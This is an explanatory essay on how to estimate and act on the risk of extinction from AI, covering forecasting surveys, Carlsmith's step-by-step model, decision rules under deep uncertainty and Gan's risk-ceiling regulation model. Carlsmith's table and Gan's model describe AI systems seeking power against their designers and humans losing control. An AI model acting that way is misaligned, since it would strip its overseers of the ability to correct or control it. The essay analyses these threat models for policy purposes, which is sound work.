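Survey results depend heavily on who takes part. Before a public event at Harvard, the audience answered a slightly altered version of the 2023 question and gave a mean of 50.5%, three times the researchers' figure. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 AI models from 33 developers answered the researchers' question. Their agreement with human experts is weak evidence, since models learn from text that people wrote, including discussions of these surveys.

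### The case against using the numbers in policy

Narayanan and Kapoor think forecasters have neither comparable past cases nor a reliable theory to work from. In their view, other extinctions and technological revolutions differ too much from AI to serve as a *reference class*, a set of similar cases used to estimate an outcome's probability from how often it occurred.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) confirms that there is no consensus on the best way to model AI risk. Nuclear engineers can estimate the chance of an accident by listing the ways in which parts of a reactor fail and combining their probabilities. This requires knowing most of those ways in advance. But general-purpose AI operates in far more varied settings, and its mistakes can be hard to notice.

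This leaves judgement, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't tell whose judgement is good. Suppose two forecasters answer 100 questions about events that each have a one-in-a-million chance. One gives the correct probability and the other gives 1%. Almost certainly none of the events happens, and the second forecaster's squared error is 0.0001 per question. Answering 50% just once, about an event that doesn't happen, gives a squared error of 0.25, which is 25 times the total for all 100 exaggerated answers. Somebody could therefore be among the best forecasters in the world while overstating rare risks by a factor of 10,000.

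Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that restricts what people can do owes them reasons they could accept, and that a probability nobody can check is a poor reason. This doesn't rule out all policies against AI risk. They favour measures that help under many different assumptions, an approach they develop in *AI as Normal Technology*.

AI Impacts replies that policymakers have to guess how dangerous a technology is whether they rush it or regulate it, and that the considered guesses of thousands of researchers are often better than the unstated guesses of a few officials. It concedes that these forecasts are probably not very reliable and suggests using them mainly as a reason to investigate further.

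Scott Alexander had already defended the numbers on different grounds in *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* (2024), arguing that a probability is a more precise way to say "unlikely" and doesn't by itself imply that anyone has good evidence. Verbal estimates can mean different things to different people. In 1951 the CIA analyst Sherman Kent asked colleagues what they had meant by a "serious possibility" of a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

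Forecasters can also point out that people predict unique events with some success. Every election and war is unique in some respects, and superforecasters have good records on both. Short-run AI forecasts can be scored too. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* reports that a group's combined forecasts for 2025 were about right on AI benchmarks but too low on revenue growth.

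It is difficult to judge forecasts for 2100 from short-run results. The Forecasting Research Institute checked the tournament's short-run forecasts in September 2025. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts 8.6%. AI reached that standard in July 2025. This is only a modest reason to be wary of the superforecasters' low estimates of AI risk, because people who did better on the short-run questions were not noticeably more or less worried about extinction.

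Researchers have tried to get around the scoring problem by asking people to predict each other's answers, which they can check straight away. This tests whether someone understands what other forecasters think, but the whole group can still be wrong. These predictions can also confuse readers. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* record that the institute had to correct its report because it had presented figures as the probabilities of each scenario when they were predictions about how panellists would later describe AI progress.

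Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should treat an estimate of 5% as a measurement. Their argument works less well against someone who uses the numbers to see which policies make sense across a wide range of estimates. It also applies to reassuring figures, so anyone who rejects a 10% estimate as too unreliable to justify a restriction can't use a 0.1% estimate to justify a launch.

### Multiplying the steps

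A forecaster can try to make an estimate easier to check by breaking it into steps. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith did this in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which he first circulated in 2021. His question was whether AI that seeks power against its designers' wishes would cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have happened:

| Step | Probability | Running total |
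|---|---|---|
| Building AI that plans, understands strategy and is highly capable becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that never seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would, but still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some of those systems seek power and cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
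| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The table makes disagreement easier to locate. A reader who thinks 5% is far too high has to say which step is less likely than Carlsmith thinks. But small changes to the steps change the total a lot. Raising each of the first five probabilities by a fifth gives 13%, and lowering each by a fifth gives 1.7%. People who reviewed the report for Carlsmith gave totals from less than 0.001% to more than 77%.

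Yudkowsky thinks the method pushes estimates down, an error he calls the *multiple stage fallacy*. People dislike giving any step a probability near 100%, so someone who lists enough steps can make almost anything look unlikely. His example is Nate Silver's 2015 article on Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican nomination. Silver listed six hurdles, gave Trump about a 50% chance at each, and arrived at roughly 2%, but Trump won the nomination.

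One upset doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, but it may have been too low, because a candidate who has cleared five hurdles is probably much stronger than he looked at the start. His chance at the sixth should be well above 50%. The same applies to Carlsmith's table. If AI had already caused a trillion dollars of damage by seeking power, we'd have learned that the systems are capable and that our safeguards are poor. The probability of the next step has to reflect this, which makes it hard to estimate, because it's hard to imagine being in that situation.

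A single chain also leaves out other routes to the same disaster. Carlsmith's total doesn't include catastrophes caused by a dictator or terrorist using an obedient AI, or any catastrophe after 2070. He later raised his estimate to above 10%.

But the fallacy doesn't show that the true risk is high, since the same trick can also make survival look unlikely. If survival requires six safeguards to work and each has a 60% chance, humanity has less than a 5% chance of surviving. Someone who lists the steps to disaster rather than the steps to safety is partly choosing which outcome needs explaining.

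In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) list the steps without giving numbers. In one sequence, an AI-related hazard has large effects, the effects spread, intervention fails, and humanity fails to recover. They argue that each step needs its own evidence. For example, evidence that AI could cause a severe disaster isn't evidence that nobody would survive, since people live in many places and can adapt. Leaving out numbers avoids false precision, but a planner using Jones's or Bostrom's formula still has to choose a number.

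### Why long arguments can persuade too easily

People also make the opposite mistake of finding a long story more convincing than they should. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1983) asked one group of professional forecasters how likely a complete break in diplomatic relations between the United States and the Soviet Union was, and another group how likely the same break was together with a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second group gave higher probabilities, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made the story easier to believe.

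Breaking an argument into steps corrects this mistake but risks the one that worries Yudkowsky. A sensible check is to also estimate the probability of the conclusion directly, then work out why the two estimates differ.

Another problem with relying on people who have studied the argument closely is that people tend to stop reading when they find a step implausible, as the economist Philip Trammell points out in *But Have They Engaged with the Arguments?* (2019). Suppose 1,000 people read an argument with ten steps, and at each step a fifth of those remaining reject it and stop reading. About 107 people reach the end, and all of them believe the conclusion. Someone who asked only these experts would find unanimous support for an argument that 89% of readers had rejected.

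The people who left may have been wrong, or may have left without a good reason. Trammell's point is about how much weight agreement among the remaining experts deserves. It's a reason to discount a high median among AI safety specialists, but it applies much less to the 2023 survey, because most of its respondents had not specialised in the subject.

### The optimizer's curse

Even if each estimate is as likely to be too high as too low, the option with the highest estimate tends to be worth less than its estimate. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. If three projects are all worth nothing, and their estimates have independent errors with a typical size (standard deviation) of 1, the highest estimate will be 0.85 on average. With ten such projects, it will be about 1.5.

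The curse is worst when some estimates are much less certain than others, because the option with the largest errors is the most likely to rank first by luck. Comparing the expected value of launching superintelligence with that of an ordinary health programme is such a case, since the estimate for superintelligence is much less certain.

In *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally* (2011), Karnofsky recommended a Bayesian correction. Before looking at the estimate, decide what actions of this type are usually worth. This is the *prior*. Then combine it with the estimate, giving more weight to whichever is more precise. If the prior is a normal distribution (a bell curve) centred on 0 with spread s, and the estimate has normally distributed errors with spread e, then

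adjusted value = estimate × s² / (s² + e²).

For a prior spread of 1, an estimate of 1,000 and an error spread of 10, this gives 1,000 × 1/101, or about 10, which is 99% less than the original estimate. If the error spread is 1,000, as it might be for a figure that someone largely made up, the adjusted value is about 0.001. When errors grow in proportion to the claim, a bigger promise is eventually worth less than a smaller one, so Pascal could refuse the mugger's offer.

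The result depends heavily on the shape of the prior. Under a normal prior with a standard deviation of 1, the chance of a value of 10 or more is about one in 10²³, so someone who measured 1,000, give or take 10, should conclude that the prior was wrong.

A *heavy-tailed* prior leaves more room for extreme values. A few wars and pandemics account for a large share of all the deaths from wars and pandemics, so this is often the more realistic choice. With a Cauchy distribution, whose probability density at large values falls only with the square of the value, the adjusted figures are very different:

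| Prior, centred on 0 with scale 1 | Estimate 1,000, error spread 10 | Estimate 1,000, error spread 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9.9 | 0.001 |
| Cauchy | 999.8 | about 1 |

The heavy tail almost completely undoes the adjustment when the estimate is precise, but much less so when the errors are as large as the estimate, which is closer to the situation with AI. Even then, a planner with a Cauchy prior gives the claim about 1,000 times as much weight as one with a normal prior, and a prior with a still heavier tail would leave the planner vulnerable to Pascal's mugging.

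Karnofsky's argument applies to figures like Bostrom's 1,400 years. Life expectancy has roughly doubled since the nineteenth century, and no medical advance has multiplied it by 35. A planner with a prior based on this record would greatly reduce the 1,400-year figure, which would also lower the 97% limit. But the argument applies equally to the enormous losses on the other side, such as Bostrom's 10⁵² future lives, so it does not by itself favour either building AI or waiting.

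### Limiting how much one argument can count

Karnofsky went further in *Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking* (2014). In *sequence thinking*, a person puts everything they believe into one model, multiplies it out and acts on the result. In *cluster thinking*, they look at the decision from several angles, such as a calculation, the record of similar decisions and what well-informed people advise. They give each angle some weight but limit that weight, with a lower limit for less reliable angles.

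Suppose a planner gives 10% weight to a model that values an early launch at +1,000 and 90% to considerations that value it at −10. The weighted average is 100 − 9 = +91, so the planner launches because of a model they mostly distrust. If no consideration can count for more than 10 in either direction, the average becomes 1 − 9 = −8, and they wait.

Karnofsky prefers cluster thinking for the final decision, mainly because models contain mistakes nobody has noticed. If a single model leads to an extreme recommendation and every other consideration counts against it, the best explanation is often a mistake in the model. He still thinks sequence thinking is useful for finding ideas and for explaining exactly where people disagree.

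If the 1,000 is correct, the limit makes the planner ignore nearly all of a real benefit, and the method gives no way to choose between a limit of 10 and one of 500. Bounded utility has a similar problem, although the limit here applies to an argument instead of an outcome. A cluster thinker could still respond very strongly to a large danger if several independent arguments all pointed to it. Cluster thinking also does not guarantee a low estimate, as Karnofsky's own estimate of 50% shows.

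### Who has to justify the number?

The philosophers David Thorstad and Richard Chappell disagree about what to do when a calculation depends on a probability that nobody has properly defended. Their dispute concerns the *time of perils* hypothesis, which holds that existential risk is high now but will soon fall to a very low level and stay there.

In *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), Thorstad showed why so much depends on this hypothesis. If humanity faces a 20% risk of extinction in every century, for ever, it can expect to survive for four more centuries. A safety programme that cuts this century's risk by a tenth, to 18%, raises that to 4.1 centuries. The gain is small because the risk returns to 20% in the next century. In this model, removing a fraction f of this century's risk adds exactly f centuries to humanity's expected survival, however high the risk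 is.

Now suppose surviving this century guarantees a million safe ones. The same programme is then worth 2% of a million centuries, or 20,000. Thorstad argued that this hypothesis is probably false, and concluded that high current risk may be a reason to think reducing it is *less* important.

Chappell replied in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* that "probably false" isn't enough to dismiss the hypothesis. If it has even a 1% chance of being true, the programme is worth at least 200 centuries in expectation. The tenth of a century in the other model would matter more only if that chance were below about one in 200,000. Chappell calls it a mistake to calculate expected value from the most likely model alone, since most of the value may come from another model.

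Thorstad complained that people in this debate assign "nontrivial" probabilities to bold claims without offering new evidence for them. He thinks anyone who makes a strong and initially implausible claim should have to argue for it at length. Otherwise, anyone could invent a story with enormous stakes, assign it a 1% probability, and use it to determine the result of the calculation. He illustrated this with a deliberately silly example, the "time of carols".

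Chappell replied that this misdescribed his post. He had used the 1% as an illustration for people who already find the hypothesis somewhat plausible, not to persuade anyone who considers it negligible. He also doubted that the silly comparison was fair. As another participant observed, people generally want to avoid disasters and will work to reduce the risk, while hardly anyone has a lasting desire for the carols.

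Chappell is right about the arithmetic. A critic who accepts expected value has to argue that the probability is tiny, and showing that the evidence is inconclusive falls far short of that. But as Thorstad points out, the arithmetic doesn't support the 1% itself. He declines to publish his own figure because he doesn't think his arguments justify one. Similarly, the calculation in Binder's timing model doesn't support its assumption that a successful superintelligence would end all other threats to humanity. This assumption is a version of the time of perils hypothesis, and much of the case for reducing AI risk for the sake of the distant future depends on how likely that hypothesis is.

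## If nobody knows the odds, what should decide?

Thorstad and Chappell argue about how to defend a probability. Tyler Cowen thinks nobody can defend one for AI's long-run effects. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, he argued that these effects are unforeseeable and that we should build AI anyway. Scott Alexander replied in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy* that not knowing what will happen is no reason to expect it to go well.

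### Cowen's case for going ahead

Cowen compares AI to the printing press. Nobody at the time foresaw that printing would help bring about the scientific revolution, or that it would spread the writings of Lenin and Hitler. He thinks anyone who could replay history would still choose to have the printing press. People were no better at predicting the effects of fire or fossil fuels, so he recommends "radical agnosticism" about AI, which means treating every specific scenario, including extinction, as unlikely.

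He also thinks people who study AI risk tend to become more worried because destruction is easier to describe than how the many parts of a society would adapt and hold together. In his view, the longer people argue about the future from first principles, the more pessimistic they become.

Cowen anticipates the objection that nobody would board a plane without knowing whether it could land. He answers that we can't stay on the ground. Most Americans alive today have known only American dominance and fairly slow technological change, and he expects both to end soon whatever anyone decides about AI. A country that rejects AI would still face the upheaval, but without the benefits, which might include help with other existential risks. He also thinks waiting would give China the lead, and sees no prospect of an international agreement. He still supports work on making AI safe, and has funded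 some of it.

### Alexander's reply

The *safe uncertainty fallacy* is Alexander's name for concluding "it'll be fine" from "we have no idea what will happen". He looks for a stronger version of Cowen's argument and considers three possibilities.

The estimated risk depends on which precedents we choose. No major invention has ever killed everyone, which suggests that the risk is low. But Alexander says that about a dozen times, one human ancestor gave rise to a more intelligent species that then wiped it out, which would suggest a risk near 100%. To choose between these estimates, we need an argument that one set of precedents is better than the other, which Cowen doesn't give.

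The number of possible futures doesn't by itself make any one of them, including extinction, unlikely. Alexander imagines that astronomers spot an alien starship a hundred miles long heading for Earth. The aliens might be scientists or missionaries, or they might have died long ago. If someone listed 100 possibilities and the aliens killed everyone in only one, the risk wouldn't therefore be 1%. The possibilities aren't equally likely, and anyone could make the risk look smaller by lengthening the list.

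Alexander says it is a mistake to assume a risk is zero until somebody proves otherwise. He says doctors did this with the new coronavirus when they took a lack of studies on human-to-human spread as evidence that it didn't spread between people. He puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 33%, and asks what number Cowen means by calling it a "distant possibility".

Alexander is right that unpredictability isn't reassuring in itself. Each detailed story of how AI kills everyone may be very unlikely, but the chance of extinction is the chance that any one of them happens. A thousand separate stories, each with a one in 10,000 chance, would add up to a 10% chance.

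His own rule for complete ignorance has a similar problem, though. He says that if we know nothing at all about a statement, we should give it a probability of 50%. If we divide the future into extinction and survival, that makes extinction 50% likely. If we divide it into extinction, survival under AI rule and survival in freedom, and treat all three alike, it is 33% likely. The answer depends on how we draw up the list, which was his complaint about the starship. (His 33% for AI doesn't come from this rule. It is a judgement he reached after thinking about the subject.)

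He also doesn't answer Cowen's best argument, which is that the choice is between AI and some other upheaval, not between AI and the world as it was. A good decision does have to compare AI with what would happen otherwise. But Cowen's comparison depends on his own predictions, such as that AI will help with other risks and that its benefits will considerably outweigh its harms. If nobody can foresee the effects of AI, Cowen can't either. And even if great changes are coming anyway, we might be better off if AI came more slowly.

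In *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk* (2023), Cowen put more weight on the burden of proof. He said people who fear AI need to make a more convincing case, and that they are too willing to reduce freedom and give the state more power because of a risk that is far from certain. This is a reason to be careful about restrictions, but it isn't evidence that AI is safe.

### Not knowing the odds, and not knowing the outcomes

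In 1921 the economist Frank Knight described a form of uncertainty in which people can list the possible events but can't give them probabilities. John Kay and Mervyn King (2020) use the term *radical uncertainty* for a worse situation, in which people can't even think of all the events that matter. Deep uncertainty, as defined earlier, covers both.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues argue in *Dark Speculation* (2025) that with advanced AI we face a worse problem than unknown odds, because some of the harms may be ones that nobody has imagined. When regulators assess a new drug, by contrast, they may not know how often it will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage looks like and how to test for it.

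Philosophers use the word *cluelessness* for a related difficulty in judging whether an act will do more good than harm in the long run. Hilary Greaves distinguished two forms of it in a 2016 paper. In simple cluelessness, we have no reason to expect the unknown effects to be good rather than bad. Driving to the shops changes the traffic, which may change which children are born decades later, but we can reasonably treat the good and bad possibilities as cancelling out. In complex cluelessness, we have reasons on both sides but no way to weigh them, so we can't assume they cancel out. Slowing down American AI companies would give safety researchers more time, but it might also help a less careful rival catch up.

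*Axiological Cluelessness* (2025) examines whether we can know that the far future will be good. Calculations that assign enormous value to preventing extinction typically assume that people will have good lives for 100 million to 10 billion years. Yet Philip Tetlock found that experts' political and economic forecasts became little better than chance after about five years. Karl Popper argued that history depends on the growth of knowledge, and that nobody can predict future knowledge without already having it.

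The paper argues that if we know nothing about whether the far future will be good or bad, we should consider both equally likely. The far future's expected value then falls from perhaps 10²⁸ to zero, so preventing extinction is worth only the lives the disaster itself would take. By that measure, some global health charities do more good for the same money.

This conclusion holds only if the odds are exactly even. Suppose the future will be worth either 10²⁸ or −10²⁸, and we can say only that the chance of the good outcome is between 49% and 51%. Its expected value then lies anywhere between −2 × 10²⁶ and 2 × 10²⁶, and both figures are far larger in magnitude than anything a health charity could achieve. So complex cluelessness leaves us unable to compare the future's expected value with the charity's, and doesn't favour the charity.

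More recent work, such as Anthony DiGiovanni's, adds the problem of *unawareness*. People can't weigh outcomes they haven't thought of, so even a wide range of expected values may leave out something important.

### When a range of probabilities leaves no winner

The same thing can happen with less extreme numbers. Suppose a good AI future is worth 100, extinction is worth 0, and the world without AI is worth 80. Building slowly halves the risk, but the delay lowers the value of the good future to 90. Estimates of the risk from building now run from 1% to 40%, and nobody can justify a narrower range. The expected values at the two ends are:

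| Option | If the risk is 1% | If the risk is 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | 99 | 60 |
| Build slowly | 89.6 | 72 |
| Don't build | 80 | 80 |

A planner with a single estimate of the risk would build now if that estimate was below about 18%, build slowly if it was between 18% and 22%, and not build if it was higher.

A planner who knows only the range could use a rule that ranks one option above another only if it has the higher expected value at every probability in the range. In the table, building now has a higher expected value than not building at 1% but a lower one at 40%, and the order of every other pair of options also reverses somewhere between those probabilities, so the planner can't rank any of them. Better evidence would help, even if it fell well short of a precise estimate. If researchers could show that the risk was at most 15%, building now would have the highest expected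 value throughout the remaining range.

Some philosophers think that people should always have a single probability for a claim, however rough. Adam Elga argued for this with a pair of bets on the same claim. One bet pays $15 if the claim is false and costs $10 if it is true. The other reverses these payoffs. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. But a person who thinks the claim's probability is somewhere between 10% and 80% can't say that either bet has a positive expected value, so they may turn down both. This is a good reason to look at related decisions together, but it doesn't establish which single probability a planner should use for AI.

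### Preparing for the worst case

A planner who can't rank the options by expected value could instead choose the one that does best under the least favourable probability. In the table, that means comparing 60, 72 and 80, so the planner doesn't build.

A stricter version ignores probabilities and compares only the worst outcomes. Extinction is possible whether the planner builds now or builds slowly, so the rule forbids both, even if the risk is one in a trillion and the benefit is enormous.

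The milder version avoids that extreme, but it considers only the top of the range, the 40%, and ignores the 1%. Whoever persuades the planner to take the most frightening estimate seriously therefore determines the decision.

Worst-case rules also depend on which catastrophes the planner has thought of. So far, the only catastrophe in the example comes from AI. Suppose that without AI there could be up to a 20% chance of a war or pandemic that kills everyone, and that AI would prevent it. The worst figure for not building then falls from 80 to 64, so building slowly has the best worst case, at 72 (ignoring the chance that the war or pandemic comes during the delay). Considering one more catastrophe has reversed the planner's advice. If there are catastrophes that nobody has imagined, the planner's list will always be incomplete, and applying the rule won't reveal what is missing.

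Carpenter and colleagues suggest a way to make the list longer and more credible. One group would write detailed scenarios of AI disasters, and insurance underwriters would independently estimate how likely and how costly each one was. The American government already asks insurers to do part of this for terrorism. In one exercise, they had to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium over Atlanta on a particular Tuesday morning. Carpenter and colleagues think the process would also restrain excessive pessimism, because underwriters could give implausible scenarios a low probability. But they acknowledge that it can't remove all the uncertainty, and the underwriters' estimates would be as hard to check as any other forecast of AI risk.

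### Keeping regret small

The statistician Leonard Savage suggested looking at missed opportunities as well as bad results. The *regret* of an option is how far its result falls short of the best result available in the same circumstances. The *minimax regret* rule is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest.

If the risk is 1%, building now is best, so not building has a regret of 99 − 80 = 19. If the risk is 40%, not building is best, so building now has a regret of 80 − 60 = 20. Building slowly has regrets of only about 9 and 8 in these two cases, so the rule recommends it. The rule suits a planner who would regret both a needless ban and a reckless launch.

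However, adding an option nobody chooses can change the answer. Suppose a company proposes a crash programme that would raise the value of success to 120 but double the risk. Its expected value is 117.6 at the low end of the risk range and 24 at the high end. The crash programme is now the best option when the risk is low, so the regret of building slowly rises from 9 to 28. The largest regret of building now is still 20, compared with 56 for the crash programme and about 38 for not building. The planner therefore switches from building slowly to building now, despite having learned nothing new about either.

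### Looking for plans that hold up

At RAND, an American policy research organisation, Robert Lempert and colleagues developed *robust decision making* for problems such as planning water supplies in a changing climate. Analysts test a proposed plan in a computer model under thousands of different assumptions. They look for the conditions in which it fails, revise the plan to cope with them, and test it again. They want a plan that does acceptably well in most of the futures they can model, even if it isn't the best in any of them.

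Suppose everyone involved would accept any result in the table of at least 70. Building now fails this test if the risk is above 30%, while building slowly and not building pass throughout the range. The planner could end the analysis there, or could look for evidence about whether the risk is above 30% and prepare to change course if it is. With this rule, unlike the others, the planner learns what to find out next.

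The recommendation depends on the standard people set. If they demand at least 85, not building always fails, building slowly fails once the risk is above 11%, and building now fails once it is above 15%, so no option is robust. Counting how many of the modelled futures a plan survives doesn't solve this, because that treats every future as equally likely. Changing course is also possible only while someone is still in control. A water authority can build another reservoir after a drought, but nobody could change course after human extinction.

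Some recent policy proposals follow a similar approach. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, want governments to avoid overregulating AI in the short term while they build the capacity to regulate it well if the need becomes clear. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) says governments can't wait for certainty because transformative AI may arrive within ten years and building that capacity takes years. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* supports preparing now and slowing down only if automated AI research crosses thresholds governments have set in advance.

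These measures sacrifice little compared with a ban, and they make sense at most probabilities between 1% and 40%. They don't settle what to do once the preparations are complete. A government with excellent inspectors would still have to decide whether their findings justify stopping.

### A monthly limit on risk

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) lists four ways the US government could slow AI development. The government could temporarily stop companies from improving their models. It could require them to use, for example, 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. It could let them use only models that are at least nine months old to help with AI research. Or it could require each company to keep the existential risk it poses, as estimated by outside assessors, below a limit such as 1% a month.

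The AI Futures Project considers the risk limit the best of the four if it is done well, because it targets the danger itself. A company could meet it by using a safer design or watching its models more closely, as well as by slowing down. But a limit of 1% a month still allows a lot of risk. American aviation rules, by comparison, allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophic failure per hour of flight. The Project chose 1% because it thinks a much lower limit may be unachievable if the United States acts alone. It estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, which limits how long they can wait.

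This amounts to promising to keep the risk low and not to take too long. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) asks whether a regulator can keep both promises without knowing how well safety research works.

### Gan's model

The model starts when AI can fully automate coding and ends when it dominates top experts at virtually all mental tasks. Following the AI Futures Project's example, Gan assumes this transition takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75% chance that people permanently lose control of AI. A lab initially uses 50% of its computing power to make AI more capable, 45% to serve customers and 5% for safety research. Its total computing power doubles every six months.

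The danger in any month is

hazard = (danger from running the present model + danger from advancing to a stronger one) × exp(−S),

where S is the stock of safety knowledge. Each increase of about 0.69 in S halves the hazard. Slower development doesn't reduce the danger from advancing, because the lab still takes the same steps, and it lengthens the time that people spend with each dangerous model. Delay helps only if researchers learn enough in the meantime.

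Gan limits the hazard to 0.049 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. Each milestone may arrive at most 12 months later than it would at full speed, so development can take up to 30 months.

Without any safety knowledge, just running the final model would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows. Researchers therefore have to halve the danger almost six times. If the lab used all its computing power for safety, the minimum time would be

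months needed = ln(57) / (0.236 × a),

where a is the productivity of safety research compared with Gan's central assumption. If a is 1, this comes to about 17 months, which fits within the 30. If a is below 0.57, it takes more than 30 months, and no plan of any kind can keep both promises.

The lab also has to develop the AI, so Gan looks for a plan that allows for this. The lab first spends a year using all its computing power for safety research, without making its models more capable. By then its computing power has quadrupled, so it can follow the original development path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half and use the rest for safety research. The lab reaches every milestone exactly a year late. This plan fulfils both promises as long as a is at least 0.69.

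At that productivity, the plan leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe. The 75% for full speed is based on the assumption that a is 1, under which learning first would leave a risk of only 2%. Under the plan, customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. They lose all of it over the first two years, because they get no service until development ends at month 30.

Better evidence about safety research reduces the loss caused by the promises. If the regulator can rule out any value of *a* below 1, the lab needs only 7.5 months of learning at the start and can keep serving customers afterwards. The loss over five years falls to 4.1%. The lab then does only as much safety work as the limit requires, so the risk is 8% even though the research is more productive.

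### Why the model needs no price on extinction

Jones had to decide how many years of consumption a life is worth before he could say how much risk to accept. Gan doesn't have to, because the regulator chooses a limit and the model shows whether a lab can stay within it and what services customers would lose. Gan reports the lost services and the remaining risk without converting one into the other.

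The regulator also doesn't need a probability for each possible value of a. More productive research only makes the limit easier to meet, so a plan that works at 0.69 works at every higher value. The regulator only has to know that a is at least 0.69. Without some minimum, no plan is guaranteed to work, because research that achieves almost nothing can't make the final model safe in any reasonable time. This is a worst-case rule, but it applies to something researchers might be able to measure.

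Choosing the limit still requires a value judgement. A lab could obey the rule by keeping the hazard at the limit of 0.049 a month for all 30 months, but this would amount to a 77% chance of catastrophe, slightly more than at full speed. Gan's plan does much better because its hazard reaches the limit only at the very end. Gan notes that a limit on the total risk over the whole period would control the chance of catastrophe directly.

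The guarantee also covers uncertainty only about the productivity of safety research, because the model takes the danger of each AI system as given. If the final AI system were ten times as dangerous as Gan assumes, the required learning time would rise from 17 months to about 27, and the lowest workable productivity from 0.57 to about 0.9. Gan describes the numbers as judgements rather than estimates. The central value for productivity comes from the AI Futures Project's guess that regulation could cut the risk from 75% to about 40%, which Gan treats as the effect of a one-year pause.

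In Gan's main scenario, the best time for a one-year pause is at the very beginning, which lowers the risk from 75% to 15%. Bostrom instead recommended hurrying to build the system and then pausing before release. A later pause is noticeably better only if, as models improve, safety research becomes three times as productive and half of what researchers learned early on stops being useful. Even then, pausing in the ninth month leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for pausing at once. A late pause also can't undo the danger that came before it, and at full speed the hazard passes the limit after 13 months.

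Rules that fix how labs use their computing power, by contrast, make the delay predictable but let the risk vary. If safety research achieved nothing, Gan's version of the customer and safety quotas would raise the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, and restricting labs to older models (with a 21-month lag) would raise it by about 17. Both would make society spend longer with dangerous systems and learn nothing from the delay. A limit on risk would stop development in that case, and society would miss the deadline.

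### Who would measure the risk?

A monthly limit works only if somebody can tell when a company has exceeded it. Each month, as the systems changed, assessors would have to estimate the kind of probability that Narayanan and Kapoor think nobody can justify. The AI Futures Project warns that companies would press assessors to find their models safe, and that a hostile government could use such subjective judgements to punish a company it disliked. Quotas for computing power are easier to check and harder to abuse.

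Dario Amodei's proposals rely less on a single risk estimate. He argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies should improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention can keep up. He then set out principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Mowshowitz lists these in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) as risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing. Under the speed limit, a company would have to wait before using a new model to help build the next one. Parekh reports in *AI* (2026) that Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, and that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself.

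Anyone can check whether a waiting period has been observed without estimating the chance of extinction. But like the quotas, it sets the length of the delay, not the level of risk. Two or three months might be ample if tests can find the dangerous faults in that time, but nearly useless otherwise. Both waits are much shorter than the year of learning in Gan's plan.

Amodei rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build it. This is a fair criticism of calculations that treat AI as a single gamble, as Jones's does, but not of expected-value reasoning in general, because a planner can give each way of building AI its own probability of disaster.

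Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei called for it to slow down. The same conflict of interest would affect the number Gan's regulator most needs, which is how productive safety research is. AI companies hold much of the evidence about this, and the more productive a regulator believes the research to be, the less computing power the companies have to take away from their customers.

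## Who judges the likely outcome directly, and why?

Gan's regulator looks for a plan that works even if safety research turns out to be fairly unproductive. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think we already know enough to predict that superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, so they want governments to stop developers from building it. Both belong to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares leads.

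For more than a decade, Yudkowsky has rejected the argument that we should worry about AI because even a tiny probability of losing everything amounts to a huge expected loss. Critics sometimes suppose that his own worry about AI rests on this argument.

### Why Yudkowsky won't argue from tiny probabilities

Yudkowsky (2013) argues in *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager Is Even Worse* that people who plan their lives around a one in 10,000 chance of a huge payoff will almost certainly get nothing. He also thinks they don't need to rely on such small chances, because anyone living shortly before the arrival of superintelligence, or of other technologies that could decide humanity's future, should be able to find medium-sized chances of affecting that future. If a project has only a tiny chance of mattering, he thinks something else should have a larger chance of doing just as much good.

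So far, this is compatible with expected value. When two projects would do equal good, the likelier one also has the higher expected value. Yudkowsky departs from the rule when a very improbable project promises a far bigger reward, because he won't let the size of the reward make up for the odds. (He has no objection to small contributions to a large effort, if the effort as a whole has a fair chance of success.)

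He has also complained that arguing from tiny odds makes people insensitive to evidence. Bostrom's argument from 10^52 future lives, for example, would reach the same conclusion even if the probability were a trillion times smaller, so someone who relies on it has little reason to check the probability. But an argument that AI has a 50% chance of killing everyone would be defeated by evidence that the chance was really one in a million.

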